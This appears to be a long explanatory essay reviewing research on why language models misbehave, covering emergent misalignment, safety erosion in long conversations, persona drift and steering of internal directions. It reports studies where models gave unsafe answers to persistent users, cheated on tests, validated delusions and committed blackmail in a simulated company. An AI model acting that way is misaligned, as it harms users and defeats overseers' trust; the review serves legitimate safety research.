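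Narrow retraining may also have damaged the models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models from four families to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. The models' answers became cruder after retraining, but they should still have played these characters well if retraining had only replaced the Assistant with a villain. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before retraining and in 73 percent after learning to write insecure code. Retraining on secure code raised the figure to 48 percent, so a large part of the change came from retraining of any kind.

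The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. Consistency fell even for characters that had nothing to do with the training, yet the models did not do detectably worse on a test of general knowledge. This selective damage partly supports the degrading reading.

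A retrained model's description of itself, like Martin's account of himself the next morning, is weak evidence of what it has become, because it can contradict the model's behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) retrained a model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the resulting versions that behaved badly, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems.

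The change is easy to reverse, or at least to hide. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misaligned answers with about 120 examples of secure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments in which retraining on harmless data removed the misconduct from general tests and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original harmful training data. Here it would be correct to infer a hidden disposition from a lapse, because the tendency was there even when the model looked well behaved. Researchers can be confident of this because they trained the tendency into the model themselves, whereas nobody has a record of where the behavior came from in an ordinary jailbreak.

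### Learned scripts

Some apparent confessions clearly draw on existing writing about AI. When a text implied that Claude Opus 4 had a secret goal, the model continued the text by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have given the model this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI systems that take over the world, and the model had evidently learned to associate them with an AI's secret goal.

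Models are also trained on a great deal of text about drunkenness. Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, made five models write as if drunk and found that they became easier to jailbreak and leaked more private information. The models must have learned this behavior from text. The placebo drinkers in Grenoble also changed without alcohol, taking more revenge the more vodka they thought they had drunk. But the men had to believe they had been drinking, while a model may only need a text that calls for a drunk character.

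People who write about being drunk describe spilled secrets and bad decisions as well as misspelled messages, and a model may learn all of these together. But earlier research cited by Costa and Vicente found that retraining on harmless text can also weaken a model's refusals. If a model learned its drunken style through retraining, some of the effect may therefore come from the retraining itself. Researchers could check by retraining another copy on equally careless messages from sober people.

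## Language models in long conversations

A language model doesn't tire during a long conversation. Its *weights*, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same from the first message to the last, and only the context changes, growing with every message. So fatigue can't explain why a chatbot is helpful for an hour and then writes something alarming. Users still tend to say the model was too worn out to keep up its manners, as they might say of a person who makes a rude remark after a fourteen-hour day.

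When a language model misbehaves late in a long conversation, "fatigue" is only a comparison. A fresh copy of the model given the transcript is just as likely to misbehave as the copy that wrote it, whereas a well-rested person doesn't become exhausted by reading the minutes of a tired colleague's day. Starting a new conversation usually removes the problem at once. Explaining the misbehavior therefore requires explaining how a long text affects the words that follow it.

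### How a long context can change behavior

A language model's instructions may lose influence as a conversation gets longer. A company usually places them at the start, and a calculation called *attention* determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next word. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the instructions received a shrinking share of attention. If a model spread attention evenly, 300 words of instructions would get half of it when the conversation was also 300 words long, and 1 percent when the conversation reached 30,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so this example exaggerates the effect.

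A model also imitates the earlier text in a conversation, including its own replies, so one concession makes another more likely. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, suggest this as one reason that refusals weaken. Models also tend to go along with positions that users keep repeating.

Mistakes can also compound. If a model guesses wrongly in its second reply what the user wants, it may base its third reply on that guess. The model may also have seen few examples of refusing the fiftieth request in a conversation. Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses single short prompts and judges each response in isolation.

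None of these mechanisms requires a hidden motive, but a fading instruction could reveal one. If the instruction had been holding back an existing tendency, that tendency would show as the instruction faded, just as Martin's envy shows when his restraint weakens. Researchers have to look at what the models do to find out whether such a tendency existed.

### What companies have reported

In February 2023, a week after opening its new chatbot to testers, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies in a tone the company didn't intend. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. These explanations resemble the view that stress, intoxication and fatigue weaken self-control rather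 than reveal true motives.

In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, and said that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that the company raised the session limit to six exchanges within days. The limits are not evidence for Microsoft's explanation that long sessions confused the model, because shorter sessions would also help if long ones revealed motives the model usually hid.

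OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a more serious problem. When a user first mentions suicide, ChatGPT may correctly refer them to a hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Taken literally, this is misleading. The training has less effect on what the model writes in a long conversation, but the conversation doesn't undo it.

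OpenAI has since tried to fix this. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable even in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for risks that emerge gradually. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), also from OpenAI, said that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long autonomous runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. That improvement would be expected if lack of practice was part of the problem, though these are OpenAI's reports about its own products.

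### A user who won't give up

Salmani and Lewis measured how well language models keep refusing when a user persists. They tested three models that anyone can download, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. The goal was to get either medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about building weapons. An automated classifier labeled every response safe or unsafe.

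For short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers examined all 2,048 resulting paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and goal. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and goal. Each message after the opening request adds one level of depth, so depth 11 is the model's 6th response and depth 101 is its 51st.

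| Model and goal | Safe at 1st response | Safe at 6th response | Safe at 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The numbers could fall like this even if the models did not become more willing to do harm. Suppose a model has a constant 10 percent chance of giving in at each response and never returns to refusing once it has. It would still be safe in 53 percent of conversations at the sixth response, close to what Salmani and Lewis found, but in fewer than 1 percent by the 51st. The real models were still safe in 15 to 44 percent at that point, so either they often returned to refusing or some conversations never led them to give in.

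Later in the conversations, the model's responses kept getting worse even though the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated conversation matters, but they say it doesn't prove that the context is the only cause. A polite follow-up question, even if rated safe, can pursue a harmful goal as effectively as an open demand. Repetition, length and earlier concessions also increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

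The study tested only two goals and three fairly small models, so it can't show how common the problem is. Because someone asked for harm in every turn of the conversation, it also measures whether models comply with harmful requests rather than whether they pursue harm unprompted.

### Twenty-three models in a programmer's long day

Most long conversations have no attacker. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions in which programmers had worked with an AI coding assistant for hours. Their main session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 assistant steps. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so no question could affect a later answer.

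Some questions invited the model to talk about itself as a programmer. For example, a model that says it has no favorite programming language in a fresh conversation might choose Python after the coding session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched an assistant's usual manner. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after real session text than after meaningless filler of the same length. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and practically zero for Claude Opus 4.1.

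The filler is a good test of the comparison with fatigue, because if length alone wore a model out, filler would have produced the same change, and it did not. The change also appeared early instead of building up over the session. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated one, had about as much effect as the actual history. Reading working conversations seems to make a model's style more direct and informal, whatever those conversations are about.

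That does not show whether Python is the model's real favorite. A revealed preference should stay the same across many different sessions, including ones where nobody uses Python. All 23 models were also continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written, so those from other companies may have been imitating Claude's manner.

Ding and colleagues then inserted a short exchange that reminded the models they were AI assistants and showed them how to answer a formatting request. This brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. But the exchange also stated outright that they have no aesthetic preferences, which nearly gave them the answers to the questions that followed. On other formatting tasks, it worked no better than a placebo exchange with the same structure but no reminder of identity. The interruption itself may therefore account for much of the effect.

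The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers extended the study to 57 sessions, the average gap under their main judge was only 0.165, and judges from five model families disagreed even about its direction. The judges agreed more about which models changed most. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was large for Claude Opus 5 (1.20) and almost zero for GPT-6, so at least one newer model still has the problem.

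Repeating instructions helped less in a different setting. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations. Over 28 turns, the models showed fewer of the symptoms they were supposed to portray. Repeating the whole description at intervals reduced the rate of this drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a brief reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. Instructions that a monitoring model wrote to correct specific behaviors reduced it by 87 percent. If the models drifted only because the description was too far back in the conversation, repeating it in full should have worked better, although each repetition applied only to the next reply.

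### Villains who become more polite

A long conversation can also make a model safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) instructed seven models to play fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each model then had more than 100 rounds of conversation. Some users interviewed the character, while others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread. At ten points, the researchers tested how the model answered new questions, some of them harmful.

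At first, the models playing characters were more willing to answer harmful questions than the same models without a character. As the conversations went on, they lost their character's style and knowledge and came to resemble the ordinary assistant, especially when users asked for practical help. They also refused more of the harmful questions and, in the interviews, more of the harmless ones. The conversations filled less than three quarters of each model's context window, so the instructions were still in context.

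Long conversations can't be uncovering a model's one true character if they lead toward harm in one experiment and away from it in another. Someone who thinks they remove a mask could explain the vampire result by saying that the vampire was a mask over a helpful assistant. But that person would also have to say that the assistant in the Salmani and Lewis experiment was a mask over something willing to explain how to build weapons.

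The accumulated text explains the difference better. In one study, a user pushed for harm throughout the conversation, while in the other, users asked about books, travel and cooking, then asked a single harmful question at the end. These 100-round conversations are also longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large public collection, so few real users would see a character fade this far.

Imitation of earlier text can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that has talked like a vampire for 50 replies has 50 examples to imitate, yet it still drifts back toward the assistant character. Post-training seems to have given the model a tendency to return to this default character that outlasts an instruction to be someone else. This is the best evidence in these studies for a stable disposition, and it suggests that the disposition is the assistant's rather than a villain's.

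### Models left to talk to each other

Users may pull models in different directions, so it makes sense to study conversations without them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

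The conversations between copies started out similar and then diverged by model. Claude Haiku commented a great deal on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained argumentative. Repeating some debates with different random choices led to similar endings, and so did removing the assigned sides. Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that in at least 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state.

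Ko and Geiping may overstate how separate different models' endings are. Their main measure divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread within one model, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But two models with the same range of endings would score 2. Several of the models they tested scored below 2, so the repeated debates and the differences in style are better evidence than this score.

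Someone looking for a model's hidden character might point to attractors, because they are specific to a model, reproducible and visible only after many turns. One proposed explanation is that when two copies of a model talk, each returns a slightly stronger version of the other's habits. A tendency to give praise that grew by 10 percent per turn would be almost seven times as strong after 20 turns. If it shrank by 10 percent per turn instead, it would fall to about an eighth of its original strength. If this explanation is right, the end of the conversation reveals a real tendency of the model, such as a mild taste for gratitude, but makes it look much stronger than it is.

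Where a model ends up in a long conversation also depends on its partner. When different models debated, their endings were on average 24 percent closer together than when each talked to itself. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means that it ends where its partner would, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. A model that moves two thirds of the way toward its partner has a rather weak character to reveal. Most of these differences are also in style, so they are little evidence of what a model would do with a chance to cause harm.

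### Systematic and scattered errors

Researchers can repeat the same long conversation many times and use the pattern of errors to help tell a tendency from a breakdown. Suppose a company asks two models to rate Ruth's work, which deserves 5 out of 10, at the end of a long conversation. Each model rates it four times from the same starting point.

| | Ratings | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
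|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Model B | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The *bias* is the distance between the model's average rating and the right answer, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of the individual ratings from that average. The squared bias plus the variance equals the total error, which is 10 for both models. Model A always rates Ruth too low, and squared bias makes up 90 percent of its error. Model B's error is all variance, because its ratings for Ruth average out to the right answer. Someone who saw a single rating of 1 couldn't tell which model had produced it.

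Even systematic error doesn't prove a disposition, because the conversation may cause it. Suppose Model A rates Ruth at 2 after a conversation full of complaints about her and at 8 after one full of compliments. Its error is systematic within each conversation, but its direction depends on the cues. Researchers therefore need to change the conversation as well as repeat it. The persistent user in the Salmani and Lewis study pushed in the same direction every time, so a model that only followed cues would also slide fairly consistently toward harm.

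Splitting error into bias and variance can also make a low rate of purposeful harm look like noise, unless someone reads what the model did in the runs that went wrong. If a model blackmails someone in 5 percent of runs, and the right rate is zero, the squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Variance then makes up 95 percent of the error, even though the model committed blackmail in every run that went wrong.

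### What repeated runs have found

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this division of errors to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question on science, programming and AI safety. As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from scatter.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much more scattered. This doesn't show that length causes scatter, since a model that is already confused may reason for longer. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on hard questions, though the trend on hard questions was noisier.

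Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this prediction is weaker than their evidence for the pattern they found. Most of their tasks had a known right answer and gave a model little incentive to aim for a wrong one. They also acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective. Long reasoning also differs from a long conversation, in which another person keeps adding text.

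In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks in two forms, with all the information in one message or spread over several. In one math problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, and in the spread-out form the model learns only later that some of them melt. Each model attempted each task ten times in each form.

Scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the information came in pieces. The models' good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112 percent, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could still solve many of the problems, but whether they did depended much more on chance. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original wording, so splitting up the text was not itself the problem.

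Models often went wrong early by guessing at missing details and offering a full solution too soon, then relied on that solution after new information had contradicted it. Repeating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it reached when it got everything at the start. Its earlier mistakes were still in the context. Minimizing the randomness in GPT-4o's word choices almost eliminated the gap between runs for single messages but left a gap of about 30 points in conversations, apparently because small differences in an early reply grew into large ones.

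All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a way to make models more reliable over several turns, still uses these figures as its starting point. The tasks test competence, so they show how a model can fail without a motive to fail, but they were unlikely to reveal a hidden motive.

Researchers could use the same method on refusals. They could save a conversation just before a model's first unsafe response and rerun it many times, varying how the user asks. If the model only supplies what the user has been pushing for, it is following the conversation. If it adds harm that nobody requested, with many different users, that would be much better evidence of a disposition of its own.

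## Measurements inside language models

Rerunning a conversation shows how often a model misbehaves, but not what differs inside it when it does. Researchers can look for that difference by recording the numbers the model computes as it writes. They can also change some of those numbers and let the model continue from the same text with the same weights. Nobody can do this with a drunk person like Martin. Electrodes on his scalp would pick up only coarse traces of his thinking, and no experimenter could reduce his envy, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the party.

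### Activations, directions and steering

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is an *activation*. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of change in these numbers. Researchers often find one by taking the difference between the average activation from replies that show some trait and the average from replies that don't.

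Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, rather than the thousands that real ones have. The average activation is (5, 5) when the model answers as the ordinary assistant and (2, 1) when it plays other characters. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), and dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To *project* an activation onto this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results.

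| Reply | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply as the assistant | (5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 |
| Average reply as another character | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 |
| A reply late in a conversation | (3, 2) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 |
| A very different late reply | (−1, 5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.4 |

*Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is writing. Adding 2 times the direction to (3, 2) gives (4.2, 3.6) and raises the projection from 3.4 to 5.4. If the model then writes differently, the direction helps to cause its behavior.

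The last two replies have the same projection but quite different activations. A low projection therefore shows that a reply is unlike the assistant's, but not what the reply does resemble.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied three publicly downloadable models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and leviathans. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 replies per character. The researchers used another model to judge whether the replies fit the character, then averaged the activations from the replies that did.

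Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the characters differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation. The most important direction was very similar in all three models. It had professional roles such as evaluator at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other, and the ordinary assistant was almost at the professional end. To measure this difference more directly, they subtracted the characters' average activation from the assistant's, as in the example above, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

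Steering away from the assistant persona made the models take on roles more completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. If the assistant persona were hiding a malicious character, steering away from it should have exposed that character, but these responses did not show one.

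Jailbreaks that assigned a role succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering. Steering toward the assistant greatly reduced their success rate, while steering away raised it only slightly.

Lu and colleagues also steered two pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants. When steered toward the assistant, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of people with a religious purpose. Pretraining had therefore already taught them to write as helpful professionals, and post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from these characters. Even if a model's real character must come from pretraining, it could be a therapist's as easily as a villain's.

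### Which conversations move a model away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models play the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further away when users talked about emotional problems, as they might with a therapist, or discussed the nature of AI. This happened whichever of three other models played the user.

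The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, which is further evidence against the comparison with fatigue. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it influences what the user says next.

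The coding result does not necessarily contradict Ding and colleagues' finding that long programming sessions changed many models' manner. Their main session was far longer, and they asked the models about themselves instead of measuring how the models answered questions about code.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift leads to harm as well as changes in style. They had models play a role for one reply and then asked a harmful question. Models further from the assistant's end of the axis gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so position on the axis accounted for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

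The evidence of harm from drift that nobody deliberately caused comes from individual conversations. In one, a simulated user who believed Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality.

### Holding a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such replies with *activation capping*, which raises any projection below a set minimum to that minimum. If the minimum in the example were 6, capping would add 2.6 times the direction to the late reply at (3, 2), moving it to (4.56, 4.08). A reply with a projection of 7 would not change.

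Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the assistant's average and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The number of harmful responses to the role-playing jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, and overall performance did not drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings from many using results from the same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

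They also replayed the troubling conversations with capping, using the same user messages. Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theory of consciousness. In another conversation, Llama had originally encouraged a user's hints at suicide, but with capping it treated them as signs of serious distress.

Capping shows that a model's position on the axis affects whether it does harm, but not why. Capping might stop the model from switching to another character, or it might strengthen a restraint on a motive that is still there. One conversation without capping fits switching better. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen's projection on the axis dropped. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

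### Directions for evil, flattery and sarcasm

Other researchers look for one trait at a time. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method can start from only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

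Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen's team found such vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up) in two small open models. The team could use the vectors to predict how narrow retraining would change a model's personality, and could control the change by steering along them. The vectors also tended to shift together during retraining, so a rise along the "evil" vector may partly reflect a change in another trait.

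Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder* rather than choosing traits in advance. This tool splits activations into many simpler patterns called features. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful retraining. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled its misconduct most strongly.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", was linked to morally questionable characters and role-playing jailbreaks. Several others involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Models retrained on different harmful data also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effects of any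 single feature. These differences are hard to explain if every kind of bad training uncovers the same malicious character.

Vetter and colleagues found that steering with a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

Internal measurements can also detect a change before it affects behavior. When only 5 percent of the retraining data was harmful, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misconduct appeared when the harmful share was larger. The view that misconduct reveals something already present is therefore right in a limited sense, because the model had changed internally before its answers showed it. But the retraining had just produced that change, so it wasn't part of the model's original character.

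### Desperation and blackmail

The nearest counterpart to an experiment on acute stress is a study at Anthropic by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), which found representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The representations for the current speaker overlap with those the researchers extracted from stories about other people, so Claude's "desperation" in its own replies may be partly the same representation it uses for a desperate character in a novel.

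The Decoder describes experiments in which Claude was given programming tasks it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose as its attempts failed, and it eventually found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Because that activity might only have reflected the failures, the researchers also steered the model. Steering it toward desperation made cheating more common, and steering it toward calm made cheating less common.

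The researchers also steered Claude in a simulated company where it could commit blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Claude blackmailed someone in 22 percent of runs without steering. The rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers increased "desperate" and reduced "calm", and fell to zero when they reduced "desperate" and increased "calm". They changed only Claude's internal state and kept the situation the same, whereas the Trier test changes a person's situation and bodily state together.

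This is strong evidence that the internal state affects misconduct, but it doesn't show how. Calm may have been restraining an existing wish to blackmail, or desperation may have created the wish. Both explanations predict more blackmail with more desperation and none with enough calm. A better test would give a desperate model an honest way to prevent its shutdown, such as appealing to another manager. If the model only wants to avoid the shutdown, it should make the appeal, but if it has a hidden wish to hurt the executive, it should blackmail him anyway.

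*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a case study of Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model that blackmailed an executive about two thirds of the time on the same prompt. One direction in the model's activations showed its choice, but steering along that direction did little to change the choice. Steering along a direction that contrasted desperation with calm did change it. So a direction can predict misconduct without causing it.

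Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the directions found in Claude work as emotions do. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganization in Claude and think the directions represent the meanings of emotion concepts. They add that brain imaging hasn't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a consistent "desperate" direction would, if anything, make Claude less like people.

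Their claim that Claude's attention doesn't narrow is less convincing, because they cite no measurement of it. A language model's attention depends on its activations, so steering could well change it. Researchers could check whether desperation reduces the influence of the rules in Claude's instructions. If so, the effect of desperation would resemble alcohol myopia. Even then, it would be unclear how far the finding applied to people. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us anything about biological brains.

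### One hidden character or many learned ones

If a language model has a hidden disposition, it should appear under kinds of pressure that have little in common. Researchers could compare a role-playing jailbreak, a meaningless string of characters, a series of failed tasks and a long talk about loneliness. They would need to find the same internal state in all four cases, and that state would have to be more specific than "unlike the assistant". The model would also have to pursue the same aims each time, without taking them from the user or the scenario. Suppressing the internal state should prevent the misconduct in all four cases.

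The toxic persona feature comes closest to meeting these conditions. It was active in all the broadly misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined, and during jailbreaks that assign the model a role. But these triggers are related, since harmful retraining and such jailbreaks can both elicit a disreputable character.

Evidence about aims, however, suggests that a model's measurable preferences belong to whichever character it is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction in a model's internal activity, found by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords or money. When the model took on an evil persona, the activity became high for phishing. The model could have deeper aims that this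 direction doesn't detect, but nothing in the result suggests that it does.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary assistant in Gemma-3-4B with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories. At a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the stories. The roles mostly added features to the assistant's instead of replacing them. On the mask view, something alien should remain underneath the assistant, but this experiment found that much of the assistant remained even when the model played a dog. Some of the overlap may come from the format, because the assistant and the roles answered similar messages while the stories came from a different kind of request.

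The same team found features that distinguish the detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story. When users expressed strong emotion, the model sometimes entered this immersed state without being assigned a role, and its replies became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma entered it at once, and Llama did so over several turns. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. In both studies, the models seem to have shifted between ways of writing they had already learned, and there was no sign of one particular underlying character.

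The Assistant Axis defines a line with the assistant at one end and the average of hundreds of characters, including a ghost, a demon and a bartender, at the other. That average isn't a character with aims of its own, although placing it opposite the assistant can easily suggest that it is.

### The limits of steering as evidence

Steering can put a model into states that no conversation would produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost certainly doesn't exactly match any activation a prompt could produce. A model can receive only a limited number of different prompts, each with its own activations, while steering can move an activation to any point between them. The proof rules out only exact matches, and a tiny difference might not change a word of the model's output. But Mishra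 and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models, and the activations they found were still far from the steered ones.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) argues that stronger steering takes activations further from the region where the model handles text reliably, so its output gets worse. Steering in a straight line can also leave the region of natural activations if that region is curved. For example, if natural activations lie on a circle of radius 5 centred on (0, 0), a straight path from (5, 0) to (−5, 0) passes through the centre, where no natural activation lies, while a path along the circle passes through (0, 5). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight and curved steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve produced outputs more like the model's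 ordinary ones.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model toward joy left its writing fluent, but steering it toward anger produced garbled profanity. Because the text was incoherent, steering toward anger may simply have damaged the model's ability to write, even though the profanity alone might look like an outburst of suppressed rage.

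The 72 percent blackmail rate was measured with added desperation, and it would apply to ordinary use only if failure or threats could raise desperation just as much. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested, but that its measured effect on internal activity ranged from 17 to 7,591 at similar strengths. Differences in how the models arrange their activations explained much of that range, so a larger response to steering does not mean that a model is more emotional.

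The researchers' choices also influence what they find. Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help develop their list of characters, which included many fantastical beings. A list of office workers might have produced a different main direction. In ordinary chats, the directions they found accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activations. They tested three models, none among the most advanced, and switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic studied more capable models, but outsiders can't repeat those experiments without access to the models' internals.

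The names of directions can also mislead. Researchers usually name a feature based on the text that activates it and the text the model produces when steered with it. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound comically evil. A feature that tracks how cartoon villains talk could easily get the same name as one that tracks a wish to do harm.
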